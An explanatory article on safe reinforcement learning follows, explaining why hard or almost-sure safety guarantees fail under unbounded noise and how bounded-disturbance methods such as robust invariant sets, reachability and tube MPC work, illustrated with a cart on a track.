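# Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning when disturbances have no bound

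## What a safety guarantee for a learning controller promises

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains controllers to do a task well while keeping to a stated constraint, such as a torque limit on a robot arm, a minimum distance between cars or an altitude corridor for a drone. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximum reward under safety constraints "during training and deployment". The definition includes training because a controller that learns on a real machine can wreck it before learning the task.

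In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings (for a drone, its position, speed and tilt), picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the step went. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to make the total reward over a run as high as possible on average. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance.

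Training an agent to maximize reward does not keep it safe. A designer can subtract reward for a crash, but the agent has to crash, at least in simulation, before it can learn from the penalty. A policy with a high average reward can also still crash occasionally if its other runs make up for the loss. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), which trains policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, calls the lack of formal guarantees a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning where safety is critical. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods and lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a policy without a model of the machine. A guarantee has to come from added assumptions, most of which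 come from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines.

### The system and its disturbances

Control theorists write the machine and its surroundings as one equation. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that translates between control theory and reinforcement learning, use the standard form:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

Here k counts time steps, x(k) is the state, u(k) is the action, and f is the dynamics, the rule that produces the next state. The disturbance w(k) is any influence on the next state that the controller neither chooses nor knows in advance. The transition probabilities of a Markov decision process represent the same dynamics and disturbance, because when the state and action are fixed, random variation in w(k) makes the next state random.

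A disturbance can be something external, such as wind, a bump in the floor or a pedestrian stepping into the road. It can also come from measurement error, because the controller acts on a sensor reading, and a correction computed for the wrong position takes the machine to the wrong place. Many texts give measurement error its own symbol, but it still affects the next state.

The disturbance w also includes model error. The model f never exactly matches the real machine (the payload is heavier than the data sheet states, or the tyres are worn), and whatever f fails to predict becomes part of w. Schoellig and colleagues explicitly combine model error and external disturbances in a single term, and *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) introduces its disturbance to cover the gap between an idealized model and the real system. For a learning controller, model error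 is often the harder source of disturbance to handle. The wind is much the same whatever the drone does, but the error of a model fitted to slow flight can grow once training leads the policy to fly faster for more reward.

A small example can carry most of the argument. A cart on a straight track must stay within 1 m of a line painted across it. Once a second the controller reads the cart's position and shifts it by a distance of its choice. With x as the distance from the line in metres, negative to the left, the dynamics are

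x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

If the cart starts at 0.40 m, the controller shifts it by −0.30 m and a gust pushes it by 0.05 m in the same second, it ends up at 0.15 m. Measurement error also counts as part of w. If the sensor shows 0.43 m when the cart is at 0.40 m, a shift meant to return the cart exactly to the line overshoots by 3 cm. The largest shift that the motor can make in one second is the cart's control authority.

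The safe set is the set of states that satisfy the constraint, which for the cart means every position from −1 m to 1 m. Papers use the term differently, which causes confusion. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the constraint set and reserves "safe set" for a region inside it, from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within the constraint forever. The two sets can differ greatly. In the paper's example of a small car on a race track, the inner region shrinks away from the track's edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A fast car 10 cm from the edge still satisfies the constraint but may already be unable to avoid violating it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, since actions that look harmless now can lead to states where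 failure is unavoidable. The cart example leaves out this difficulty because its equation contains no momentum.

A bounded disturbance is assumed never to leave a stated set of finite size. For example, a proof might assume that the wind never moves the cart more than 10 cm in a second. Papers usually assume slightly more, that the set is compact, which in ordinary finite-dimensional space means that it is bounded and contains its own boundary. The pushes from −10 cm to 10 cm form a compact set if both endpoints are included. If the endpoints were excluded, pushes could come ever closer to 10 cm, but none would be the largest. When the set is compact and the dynamics are continuous, a worst case exists and a proof can examine it.

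A disturbance is unbounded if, for any size, there is some positive probability of a larger one. It can still be small almost all the time. In the standard case, Gaussian noise (the bell curve), the probability of exceeding a given size falls very fast as the size grows but never reaches zero. A Gaussian disturbance exceeds three standard deviations about once in 370 draws and six standard deviations about once in 500 million, or once in sixteen years at one draw per second.

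### Every disturbance, most disturbances, or the average

Brunke and colleagues sort safety requirements into three levels. For a system with a disturbance w, the levels differ in which values of w the requirement has to cover.

| Level | Requirement | Quantifier |
|---|---|---|
| III, hard | the constraint holds at every step | for every w that the assumptions allow |
| II, probabilistic | the constraint holds at each step with probability p or more | for all but a share 1 − p of outcomes |
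| I, soft | a penalty discourages violations, or their expected total cost stays below a budget d | on average |

A hard guarantee for the cart would be a proof that it never passes 1 m under any sequence of pushes, as long as each push lies in the stated set. The proof uses no probabilities. It treats the wind as an opponent who knows the controller and picks the worst push each time. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write that the designer needs a model that over-approximates all the uncertainty, meaning that it allows everything the real machine can do. They say provably safe methods do not apply without such a model, and they recommend probabilistic methods when measurement errors, modelling errors and disturbances cannot be enclosed in sets.

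Brunke and colleagues treat the probabilistic requirement at p = 1 as identical to the hard one, but the two differ slightly. An almost-sure guarantee (the constraint holds at every step with probability one) allows violations in events of probability zero, while a hard guarantee covers every disturbance in its set. A hard guarantee also requires only that set, not the probability law for w that an almost-sure guarantee presupposes.

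A figure such as "99.9% safe" means little unless the reader knows whether the probability refers to one step or to the whole run. Suppose the cart stays within its metre with probability 0.999 at each step, independently of what came before. An hour has 3,600 steps, and 0.999 to the power 3,600 is about 0.027, so fewer than three hours in a hundred pass without a violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One of them, the joint chance constraint, covers the whole run by limiting the exit probability over an episode. The exit probability is the chance that the system leaves the safe set at least once within a stated number of steps.

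A requirement on the average is weaker in a different way, since it doesn't restrict how widely outcomes vary. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a toy problem in which one action, "left", brings both reward and damage, and the other ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and stops, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. If damage may not exceed 5 units on average, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It follows that about one episode in six ends with no damage, and about one in eighteen with more than 15 units.

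### Three devices for enforcing a constraint

A safety filter sits between the learned policy and the motors. It checks each proposed action and replaces any it cannot certify as safe. Wang and colleagues divide it into a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks the proposed action, and a rule for intervening. The rule may switch to the fallback, which lets the learned policy run unaltered for longest but can make the machine jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe region, or it may pick the certified action closest to the one proposed. Krasowski and colleagues add the option of masking, in which the agent can choose only from certified actions. Filters suit reinforcement learning because the safety proof concerns the filter and its model of the system, so the policy can be a neural network that nobody understands.

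The monitor can use a control barrier function, which is a function h of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set, together with a limit on how fast the controller may let h fall. In the discrete-time form that Schoellig and colleagues give, the limit is h(x(k+1)) − h(x(k)) ≥ −α(h(x(k))), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) ≤ r. For the cart, h can be 1 − |x|, and α can halve its input. When the cart is 0.6 m from the line, h is 0.4 and may drop to 0.2 in the next second, so the cart may drift out to at most 0.8 m. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and may not drop. This inequality leaves out the disturbance w. When there is one, the inequality must hold for every w in the set for a hard guarantee, or with high enough probability for a probabilistic one. Finding a suitable h is the difficult part, and Wang and colleagues note that no universal formula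 exists.

At each step, model predictive control uses a model of the system to compute the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, say the next ten seconds. It carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. In a safety filter of this type, each plan must also end in a small region where a simple controller can hold the system indefinitely, so that a safe fallback always exists. The designer wants to prove recursive feasibility, which means that if the controller can find an admissible action now, it can find one at every later step. Without that property, the system might reach a state where the optimizer finds no admissible action while the machine is still moving. Robust versions, as Brunke and colleagues describe them, shrink the constraints inside the plan by a margin that covers the worst disturbance. This margin is finite only if the disturbance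 has a bound.

### Where the bound comes from

All three devices therefore run into the same difficulty when the guarantee has to be hard. If the proof must cover every w and w has no bound, then for any correction the controller picks, some shove w puts the cart out of bounds. Papers normally assume a bound on the disturbance. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* treats disturbances as adversarial and gives that as its reason for assuming they lie in a bounded interval. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) also assumes a compact disturbance set from the outset.

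Real disturbances rarely have known bounds. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) observe that most work on robust safety assumes disturbances with known bounds. They call such assumptions "uncommon in practice" and say they lead to overly cautious controllers. They also state that under noise with unbounded support, the state leaves the safe set in finite time with probability one. This claim requires some conditions, but it holds for the cart. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) adds that design methods for deterministic systems do not apply under Gaussian noise. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) prefers normal or exponential noise as more realistic, primarily because its support is unbounded.

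A hard guarantee needs a specific bound that the combined effect of wind, sensor error and model error will never exceed, and that is small enough for the motor to correct. Some limit on the wind surely exists, because no gust on Earth is infinitely strong, and the unbounded tail of a bell curve is as much a modelling convenience as a fixed bound. But knowing that a limit exists does not help the designer much without a number for it. An engineer who cannot defend such a number can assume one anyway, settle for a probability of failure, or accept that violations will happen and work on limiting their consequences.

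## Why no policy keeps a bounded region safe forever against unbounded noise

If each step adds fresh noise with unbounded support, the system eventually leaves any bounded safe set with probability one, whatever the policy. A better controller therefore can't avoid all three options, even if it learns to read the wind more skilfully than any person could. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) states the result in a remark and gives the intuition that the tail of the distribution will eventually produce a disturbance large enough to push the system out in one step. The paper cites earlier work for the result and gives no proof. The proof is short, and in each exception to the result, a particular step of the proof fails.

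Unbounded noise is common in robotics. Mestres and colleagues point out that potentially unbounded disturbances arise naturally when a robot locates itself with a Kalman filter. The filter combines a model's prediction with noisy sensor readings, and its standard form treats the errors in both as Gaussian. Such disturbances also arise in simultaneous localization and mapping, where the robot builds a map while finding its place on it.

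### The proof

Write the dynamics as

x(k+1) = y(k) + w(k)

where y(k) is the point the controller aims at, the place where the system would land if nothing disturbed it. For the cart, y is x + u. The safe set S is compact. The noise w(k) has unbounded support, follows the same distribution at every step, and is independent of everything up to that moment, including the choice of y(k). The proof puts no limits on the controller. It may know the noise distribution exactly, remember the whole past, randomize, and aim anywhere at all.

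For each aim point y, let p(y) be the probability that y + w lands in S, and let q be the largest value of p(y) over all y. So q is the chance of surviving one step with the best possible aim. (A largest value exists because S contains its boundary. If it did not, q would be the smallest number that no p(y) exceeds, and the rest of the proof would be unchanged.)

The main step is to show that q is below 1. Each p(y) is below 1, but there are infinitely many aim points, so p(y) might still get arbitrarily close to 1. The boundedness of S rules this out. S fits inside a ball of some radius R around the origin. Let M be a number such that the noise is no larger than M at least half the time. If the controller aims farther than R + M from the origin, only a w larger than M can bring the system back into S, so p(y) is at most 1/2. If it aims within R + M of the origin, any w larger than 2R + M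 carries the system out of the ball. Because the support is unbounded, such a w has some positive probability ε, so p(y) is at most 1 − ε. Therefore q is at most the larger of 1/2 and 1 − ε.

Now suppose the system has survived k steps. Whatever happened in them, the controller picks some y, the noise is independent of that choice, and the chance of surviving the next step is at most q. Multiplying over K steps gives

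P(no exit in K steps) ≤ q^K

which tends to zero as K grows. The chance of surviving forever is no larger than q^K for any K, so it is zero. The average number of steps before the exit is at most 1/(1 − q).

The inequality holds however a policy chooses y, and training changes only that choice. A larger network or more data can therefore bring the survival probability closer to q^K but not above it. A stronger motor can't raise this limit either, because the proof already covers a controller that can aim anywhere.

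The noise can follow a different distribution at each step, as long as a single q below 1 works for every step. Independence matters more. If the wind blew forever at one unknown strength, drawn once from a bell curve, that distribution would have unbounded support. But the controller could measure the push in the first second and subtract it from then on, so a cart that survived the first second would survive forever. Real wind is partly predictable, so a controller can cancel the part it predicts, and the theorem applies to any fresh, unbounded noise that remains.

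If the constraint covers only position and the noise acts on speed, the safe set is unbounded because every speed is allowed. But if position changes at each step by the current speed, a disturbance to the speed at step k changes the position at step k + 2, before any later correction to the speed can affect it. The same argument still applies with a delay of one step, and the survival probability is at most q^(K−1).

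A hard guarantee fails at the first step because, for any aim point, some allowed w pushes the state out of the safe set. An almost-sure guarantee also fails at that step, because q is below 1. In general, a system can fail both guarantees and still have a 99.9999% chance of never leaving its safe set. For a compact safe set with fresh additive noise, however, the bound q^K rules this out because it goes to zero as K grows.

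A footnote in *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example. The system is x(k+1) = u(k) + d(k), where d is standard normal noise and the safe set is |x| < 1. The controller's best choice is u = 0, and the system still leaves the safe set in a single step with a probability of at least 30%. The exact figure is 31.7%, so the probability q of staying inside for one step is 0.683, and the probability of staying inside for ten steps is about 2%.

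### The cart under two kinds of noise

The numbers in that example are harsh because the noise is as large as the safe set. Suppose instead that the wind has a standard deviation of 0.2 m per second, and that a motor with unlimited control authority can put the cart back on the line every second. Aiming at the line is the best policy because the bell curve is symmetric and highest in the middle. The cart then leaves its track only if a push exceeds 1 m, or five standard deviations, which for Gaussian noise has a probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per step. The mean time to exit is 1/(5.7 × 10⁻⁷), or about 1.74 million seconds, which is 20 days. The chance of an exit within the first hour is about 0.2%, and the chance of lasting a year is about one in 70 million.

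Now keep the standard deviation at 0.2 m and change only the shape of the distribution. The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom looks much like a bell curve, but its tail falls off as a power of the distance, where the Gaussian tail falls off faster than exponentially. Its variance before scaling is 3, so a standard deviation of 0.2 m requires a scale of 0.2/√3, or 0.115 m. The probability of a push beyond 1 m then has a closed form:

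1 − (2/π)(arctan 5 + 5/26) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻³

The mean time to exit is 309 seconds, about five minutes.

| Size of push | Gaussian: share of pushes larger | Student-t: share of pushes larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 32% | 18% |
| 0.4 m | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.6 m | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 1.0 m | 0.000057% | 0.32% |

The distributions of the two winds nearly agree at two standard deviations but differ by a factor of about 5,600 at five, and only the behaviour at five matters for the exit. Someone who watched both carts for a minute or two might still judge the second wind milder, since more of its pushes are small. The variance, the number engineers most often report about noise, is almost useless for predicting how long the cart will last. How far data can settle the shape of the tail is a separate and difficult question.

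The tail of the noise distribution also determines how much a wider margin helps. Widening the track to 2 m on each side raises the Gaussian cart's mean time to exit from 20 days to about two million billion years, but with Student-t noise the mean rises only from five minutes to 40 minutes. The cart would need about 18 m on each side to last 20 days on average under the Student-t wind. The theorem implies that both carts eventually exit with probability one, but this has no practical importance for the Gaussian cart on the wider track. Anyone who cites the theorem against a real design therefore also has to describe the tail.

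These times are for the best possible controller, whose only task is to stay near the line. A safety filter that interferes as little as possible does worse. In their 2023 paper, Cosner and colleagues simulate a system that is nearly the cart, with the same safe set, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, and a constant push of 2 units to one side at each step, which the filter has to counteract. For noise of 0.2, their barrier condition lets the filter aim the system as far out as 98% of its current distance from the centre, and the smallest correction aims exactly there. From 0.8, the filter therefore aims at 0.78, and the chance of leaving the safe set on the next step is about 14%, compared with less than one in a million for the centred cart.

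### Where the proof breaks

The theorem requires a bounded safe set. Suppose the track has an edge only on the left, at x = 0, and extends forever to the right. The cart starts 1 m from the edge, the controller moves it 10 cm further right every second, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. As the controller aims farther from the edge, p(y) gets arbitrarily close to 1, so q is no longer below 1.

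The quantity exp(−5x) can be used to bound the chance that the cart ever crosses the edge. On average, the drift multiplies it by exp(−0.5) each second and the noise multiplies it by exp(0.5), so its expected value stays the same. If a non-negative quantity never rises on average, Ville's inequality bounds the probability that it ever exceeds a level λ by its starting value divided by λ. This quantity starts at exp(−5), about 0.0067, and exceeds 1 only if the cart is past the edge, so the cart has at least a 99.3% chance of never crossing it. The chance is below 100% because, in the first second alone, the noise has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of pushing the cart more than 1.1 m to the left.

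*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* proves a general theorem of this kind, in which the designer chooses a decreasing function of h and the controller keeps the function's average from rising. If the function is exponential and the same at every step, the bound on the exit probability does not grow with the number of steps. The paper notes that avoiding an obstacle often calls for an unbounded safe region. But the system has to keep moving away from the obstacle. A drone that may fly away from a tower indefinitely can have a good chance of never hitting it, but a drone inspecting the tower has to stay within some distance of it, which makes the region bounded again.

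The theorem also needs noise that is added to the state at full strength everywhere. Let the noise multiply instead:

x(k+1) = x(k) · exp(w(k))

If each step multiplies a positive state x by exp(w), where w is the noise, x stays positive however large w is, because exp(w) is always positive. This is a hard guarantee under unbounded noise, and it holds for a population that changes by random percentages. The safe set can even be bounded. If the noise multiplies the odds s/(1 − s) of a share s between 0 and 1 by exp(w), s never reaches 0 or 1. Both guarantees require the effect of the noise on the state to shrink to zero exactly at the boundary of the safe set. If the constraint is instead x ≥ 0.1 and the system is at 0.2, any w below −0.69 violates it. For the cart to have such a guarantee, the wind would have to die away as the cart neared the end of its metre, which rarely happens.

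The last step of the proof fails if the noise shrinks over time, because no single q below 1 bounds the chance of survival at every step. If the cart returns to the line every second and the exit probability at step k is p(k), the chance of surviving forever is the product of 1 − p(k) over all steps. This product is positive exactly when every p(k) is below 1 and their sum is finite. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 m in the first second, 0.1 m in the second, 0.067 m in the third, and so on. Under Gaussian noise, nearly all the risk is in the first second, and the chance of ever leaving is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, compared with about 0.4% under Student-t noise.

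This exception is somewhat relevant to learning because part of w is model error, which a model may keep reducing as it learns from the machine. The wind, however, does not shrink as the model improves. If Student-t noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm remains, the cart leaves its track after about five hours on average.

### Force without limit in continuous time

The remaining exception, which misled specialists for a while, concerns controllers that act continuously. The noise there is usually Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk whose steps become ever smaller and more frequent. Over a time t, Brownian motion W moves by a Gaussian amount with variance t, so its support is unbounded, but its path has no jumps. A state driven by it therefore has to pass through every point between the middle of the safe set and the outside, and a controller that reacts instantly can push back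 the whole way.

In this setting the value h of the barrier function obeys a stochastic differential equation,

dh = μ dt + σ dW

where μ, the drift, is the average rate of change of h, which the controller influences, and σ, the diffusion coefficient, is the strength of the noise. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, set out two ways to keep h positive with probability one. The first uses a reciprocal barrier, a function such as 1/h that grows to infinity at the edge, and limits how fast it may rise on average. The second uses h itself, a zero-type barrier, and asks only that μ ≥ −h wherever h is positive. This is the stochastic version of the ordinary barrier condition. It was attractive because it asks for nothing extreme near the edge: as h goes to zero, the drift only has to be no worse than about zero, which a finite force can often achieve.

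*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem for zero-type barriers with a simple counterexample. Let x be Brownian motion with no control, let the safe set be x ≥ 0, and let h = x. The drift is zero, which is at least −h wherever h is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then implies that x never goes negative. But if x starts at zero, at every later time it is normally distributed with mean zero and so is negative with probability 50%. Starting inside the set only delays the exit. From x = 1, the path reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 32%, within a hundred units with probability 92%, and eventually with probability one.

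The error in Clark's proof lay in an induction. The proof compared h with a simpler process and showed, one interval at a time, that h stays above it between successive crossings of a chosen level. This covers all of time only if the crossing times increase without limit. But a Brownian path that touches a level crosses it infinitely often in any interval starting at that moment, however short. In their example, So and colleagues prove that all the crossing times coincide, so the induction never gets past the first crossing.

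They report that at least five later works had used the false guarantee. Clark's simulation of agents avoiding one another had not exposed the error, and could hardly have done so, because a finite run that stays safe cannot refute a claim about all time.

Clark's theorem for reciprocal barriers used the same induction. So and colleagues could neither repair that argument nor find a counterexample, but they proved the theorem by another method. In continuous time, a controller can therefore keep a system inside a bounded set with probability one despite Gaussian noise, although the force it needs near the edge can grow without limit. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021) show this in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* for a one-dimensional system that has to stay below x = 1. Without noise, the reciprocal barrier allows a control that stays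 finite up to the edge. With noise, the condition gains a term proportional to σ²/h, and the required control goes to minus infinity as x approaches 1.

Even unlimited force keeps h above zero only if it grows fast enough as h shrinks. The condition given by So and colleagues uses the ratio of the drift to the squared diffusion, μ/σ². If this ratio equals γ/h with γ at least 1/2, h never reaches zero. If it equals h^(−1/2), it still grows without limit as h shrinks, but too slowly, and h reaches zero with positive probability, provided that σ does not also shrink to zero.

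Brownian motion shows where the 1/2 comes from. Wang and colleagues note in the same paper that, with σ = 1, the distance Y of a d-dimensional Brownian motion from the origin has drift (d − 1)/(2Y). On a line (d = 1), the drift is zero away from the origin, and the particle keeps returning there. In a plane (d = 2), the drift is 1/(2Y), which is the case γ = 1/2. A particle that starts away from the origin in a plane never hits it, but over time comes arbitrarily close. A controller that supplies only this much drift therefore keeps h above zero, but not above any fixed margin.

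For a continuous-time cart with σ = 0.2 m per square root of a second, the smallest sufficient drift of this form is 0.02/h metres per second, where h is the distance to the edge in metres. That is 0.2 m/s at 10 cm, 2 m/s at 1 cm, 20 m/s at 1 mm and 20 km/s at a thousandth of a millimetre. With γ = 1/2, the cart will eventually come that close.

A real motor has a top speed, so the exception doesn't apply to it. Suppose the motor can move the cart by at most V metres in a second. If the Brownian part of the motion exceeds 2 + V metres in any one second, the cart ends that second off its 2 m track, whatever the motor does. The probability of such a push is tiny for a mild wind and a fast motor, but it is positive and the same in every second, so the earlier multiplication applies and the cart eventually leaves the track.

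Sampling also removes the exception, even for a motor with no top speed. A digital controller reads its sensors, sets a command and holds it until the next reading. Meanwhile, the noise adds up to a Gaussian push that the controller has not measured and cannot correct. The positions at the sampling times then obey x(k+1) = y(k) + w(k), and the proof applies to them unchanged. Cosner and colleagues (2024) make this objection to continuous-time guarantees in general, which they say require "functionally infinite bandwidth", meaning a controller that reacts without delay.

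In Clark's treatment of noisy sensors, the guarantee of safety with probability one has a further restriction: it holds while the estimated state stays within a given distance of the true one. The estimate comes from an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems, which uses readings with Gaussian noise. The barrier was meant to work without a bound, but this guarantee depends on a bound on the estimation error.

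Faster sampling delays an exit when the noise is Brownian. If the cart corrects its position four times a second instead of once, the standard deviation per step halves to 0.1 m, so an exit takes a push of ten standard deviations. The mean time until the cart is off its track at a reading then rises from 20 days to roughly 500 trillion years. That gain depends on each gust building up gradually, so that the cart can correct its position along the way. A collision or a single wildly wrong position reading happens all at once, and faster sampling does not make it smaller.

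## The case for assuming a bound on disturbances

The proof that noise eventually drives a system out of any bounded safe set uses unbounded support only to show that q, the best one-step chance of survival, is below 1. If no push on the cart exceeds 30 cm and the controller aims at the line every second, the cart is within 30 cm of the line at the end of each second. Then q is 1, and q^K is also 1 however long the run.

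Control engineers assumed bounds on disturbances long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Hans Witsenhausen studied worst-case control of sampled systems in 1968, and Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, worked out when a controller can keep a system inside a prescribed region whatever the disturbances do. They assume that each disturbance lies in a known bounded set and attach no probabilities to its values. They call the worst-case opponent Nature, who picks each disturbance after seeing the controller's action. A controller that succeeds against this opponent can also handle an ordinary disturbance such as wind, provided it stays within the bound, so the designer doesn't need to know how likely each disturbance is.

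### The backward recursion

A robust invariant set is a set of states from which some action keeps the system inside the set for every disturbance in the assumed set W. To find the largest one, start with the safe set itself, call it C(0), and delete every state from which no action is certain to land in it. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the deleted ones, so repeat the deletion:

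C(k+1) = {x in C(k) : some allowed u puts f(x, u, w) in C(k) for every w in W}

The controller must act before w can be measured, so one action has to work for every possible w. C(k) therefore contains exactly the states from which the controller can guarantee k safe steps. If a round deletes nothing, the remaining set is robust invariant and the guarantee has no time limit. It is also the largest such set, because no round deletes a state that belongs to any other such set. From each of those states, some action keeps the system in that set for every w.

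Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, proves that a set is invariant exactly when applying this recursion once leaves it unchanged. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) uses the same shrinking sequence for a class of uncertain linear systems.

When the disturbance w is added to the state, Bertsekas and Rhodes split each round into two easier steps. They first find the aim points y for which y + w stays in C(k) for every w, then find the states from which the controller can reach one of those points.

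If W is the whole space, y + w can be anywhere, whatever y is. No aim point qualifies, so C(1) is empty after one round for any safe set smaller than the whole space. The cart with only one edge therefore gets no hard guarantee, even though it had at least a 99.3% chance of never crossing that edge.

### A cart with a limited motor

Suppose the cart's motor can move it at most 0.5 m per second and the wind can push it at most b metres. If C(k) is the interval from −c to c, the controller has to aim for a point within c − b of the line, and the motor can reach such a point from anywhere within c − b + 0.5 of the line.

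When b = 0.3 m and the recursion starts with c = 1, the permitted aim points extend 0.7 m from the line, and the motor could reach them from as far as 1.2 m. The recursion therefore deletes no positions on the track, and the whole interval is invariant. Even at the edge, the controller needs only 0.3 m of its 0.5 m.

With b = 0.6 m, the permitted aim points extend only 0.4 m from the centre, and the motor can reach them from at most 0.9 m out. Each of the first five rounds deletes the outer 10 cm on each side. The remaining interval is then narrower than the range of the wind, so the sixth round deletes everything.

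| Largest push | Time the controller can guarantee from the best starting point |
|---|---|
| 0.3 m | unlimited |
| 0.5 m | unlimited |
| 0.501 m | 500 seconds |
| 0.51 m | 50 seconds |
| 0.6 m | 5 seconds |
| more than 1 m, or no bound | none |

If the wind can push the cart one millimetre further, the guarantee that the cart stays on its track drops from forever to about eight minutes. These times are for the worst possible wind, which always blows in the same direction and overpowers the motor a little every second. The cart would usually stay on its track for much longer in a wind that kept changing direction, but the designer's assumptions don't rule out the worst wind.

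A bound has to be finite and within the control authority. The Gaussian wind with a standard deviation of 0.2 m exceeds 0.5 m about once every 80 seconds, so no bound that this motor can handle holds for that wind, even though a stronger motor would keep the cart on its track for 20 days on average.

The exact threshold depends on the machine. If the cart stood in a shallow valley that halved its distance from the line every second, the whole interval would be invariant under pushes of up to 0.5 m, even without a motor. Momentum makes the cart harder to keep inside the interval, because a heavy cart near the edge needs room to brake as well as enough force to overcome the wind.

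### What boundedness does and what closedness does

Compactness requires the disturbance set W to be bounded. This matters because the recursion yields aim points only if W fits inside the safe set with room to spare, and an unbounded W cannot fit inside a bounded safe set.

Requiring W to be closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary, only ensures that a largest push exists. If the cart's W lacks its endpoints, the designer can add them without changing the permitted aim points, because the safe set contains its own boundary.

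Whether the sets of states and actions are closed matters more. The recursion may go on removing states forever, in which case the natural candidate for an invariant set is the intersection of all the sets C(k). From any state in this intersection, the controller can guarantee a safe run of any finite length, but not necessarily one that never ends.

Suppose a controller places a ball near the top of a hill, the ball's distance from the top doubles every second, and the constraint fails once that distance exceeds 1 m. The controller may choose any starting distance greater than zero. If it chooses 1/1024 m, the constraint holds for ten seconds, and halving that distance adds another second. The controller can therefore satisfy the constraint for any finite time, but no allowed starting distance satisfies it forever. If zero were also allowed, the controller could satisfy the constraint forever,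 because a ball placed exactly on top stays there.

Bertsekas gives an example with the same defect and shows that compactness removes it. For continuous dynamics with an additive disturbance, he assumes that the safe set and the action set are compact. A state that belongs to every C(k) has, for each k, an action that is good for k steps. Because the action set is compact, these actions accumulate around at least one allowed action, which is good for every k.

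In practice the recursion may have to stop before it converges, and the set C(k) then guarantees safety for only k steps. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) analyses the opposite approach for linear systems. This approach starts from a small set already known to be invariant and repeatedly adds the states from which the controller can force the system into it. Every set it produces is invariant, so the designer can stop at any point and have a guarantee with no time limit, but for a smaller region. Under the paper's conditions, the sets grow to fill the largest invariant set, except possibly its boundary.

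### Games, tubes and barriers

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability turns the recursion into a game with a score. As with a barrier function, let h be non-negative exactly on the safe set. The value V(x) is the lowest h that the system will ever reach from x if the controller plays as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. In discrete time it satisfies

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

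The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest robust invariant set. For the cart with h = 1 − |x| and pushes of up to 0.3 m, V(x) is the smaller of 1 − |x| and 0.7, because h is lowest either at the start or after a later push of 0.3 m away from the line.

The standard numerical method stores V on a grid over the state space. With 100 points per dimension, a drone model with six state variables needs a trillion grid points. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put the practical limit of exact computation at six continuous dimensions. The boundary of the largest invariant set can also have corners. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) points out that a designer cannot then build a control barrier function on that set, because the function has to be differentiable.

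Tube model predictive control plans as if there were no wind and adds a simple rule that pulls the real system back towards the plan. The possible deviations form a tube around the plan, and the tube's width sets the plan's safety margin. The method doesn't compute the largest set.

Without the correcting rule, the cart's deviation from the plan could grow by 0.3 m every second and reach 1.2 m after four seconds, so no plan of that length could be safe. If the rule cancels each deviation one second later, the tube extends at most 0.3 m on either side of the plan. The plan then has to stay within 0.7 m of the line and shift the cart by at most 0.2 m per second, since the correction may need the other 0.3 m.

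The region in which each plan has to end can be the line, where the plan stops. Recursive feasibility follows, because one second later the controller can follow the rest of the old plan and add one more second of standing still. The tube method avoids the huge grid, but it solves an optimization problem at every step. Schoellig and colleagues note that this problem is nonconvex for nonlinear dynamics, which makes it hard to solve.

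A robust barrier condition covers only the next step. The earlier barrier condition, under which h may halve each second, let a cart at 0.6 m move out to 0.8 m. If the wind can add 0.3 m, the controller has to aim at 0.5 m or less. Checking the condition takes little computation, but the condition forbids some safe moves. When the cart is on the line, for example, the controller may aim only up to 0.2 m to either side, although the motor could shift the cart by 0.5 m and the cart would still be guaranteed to stay on the track.

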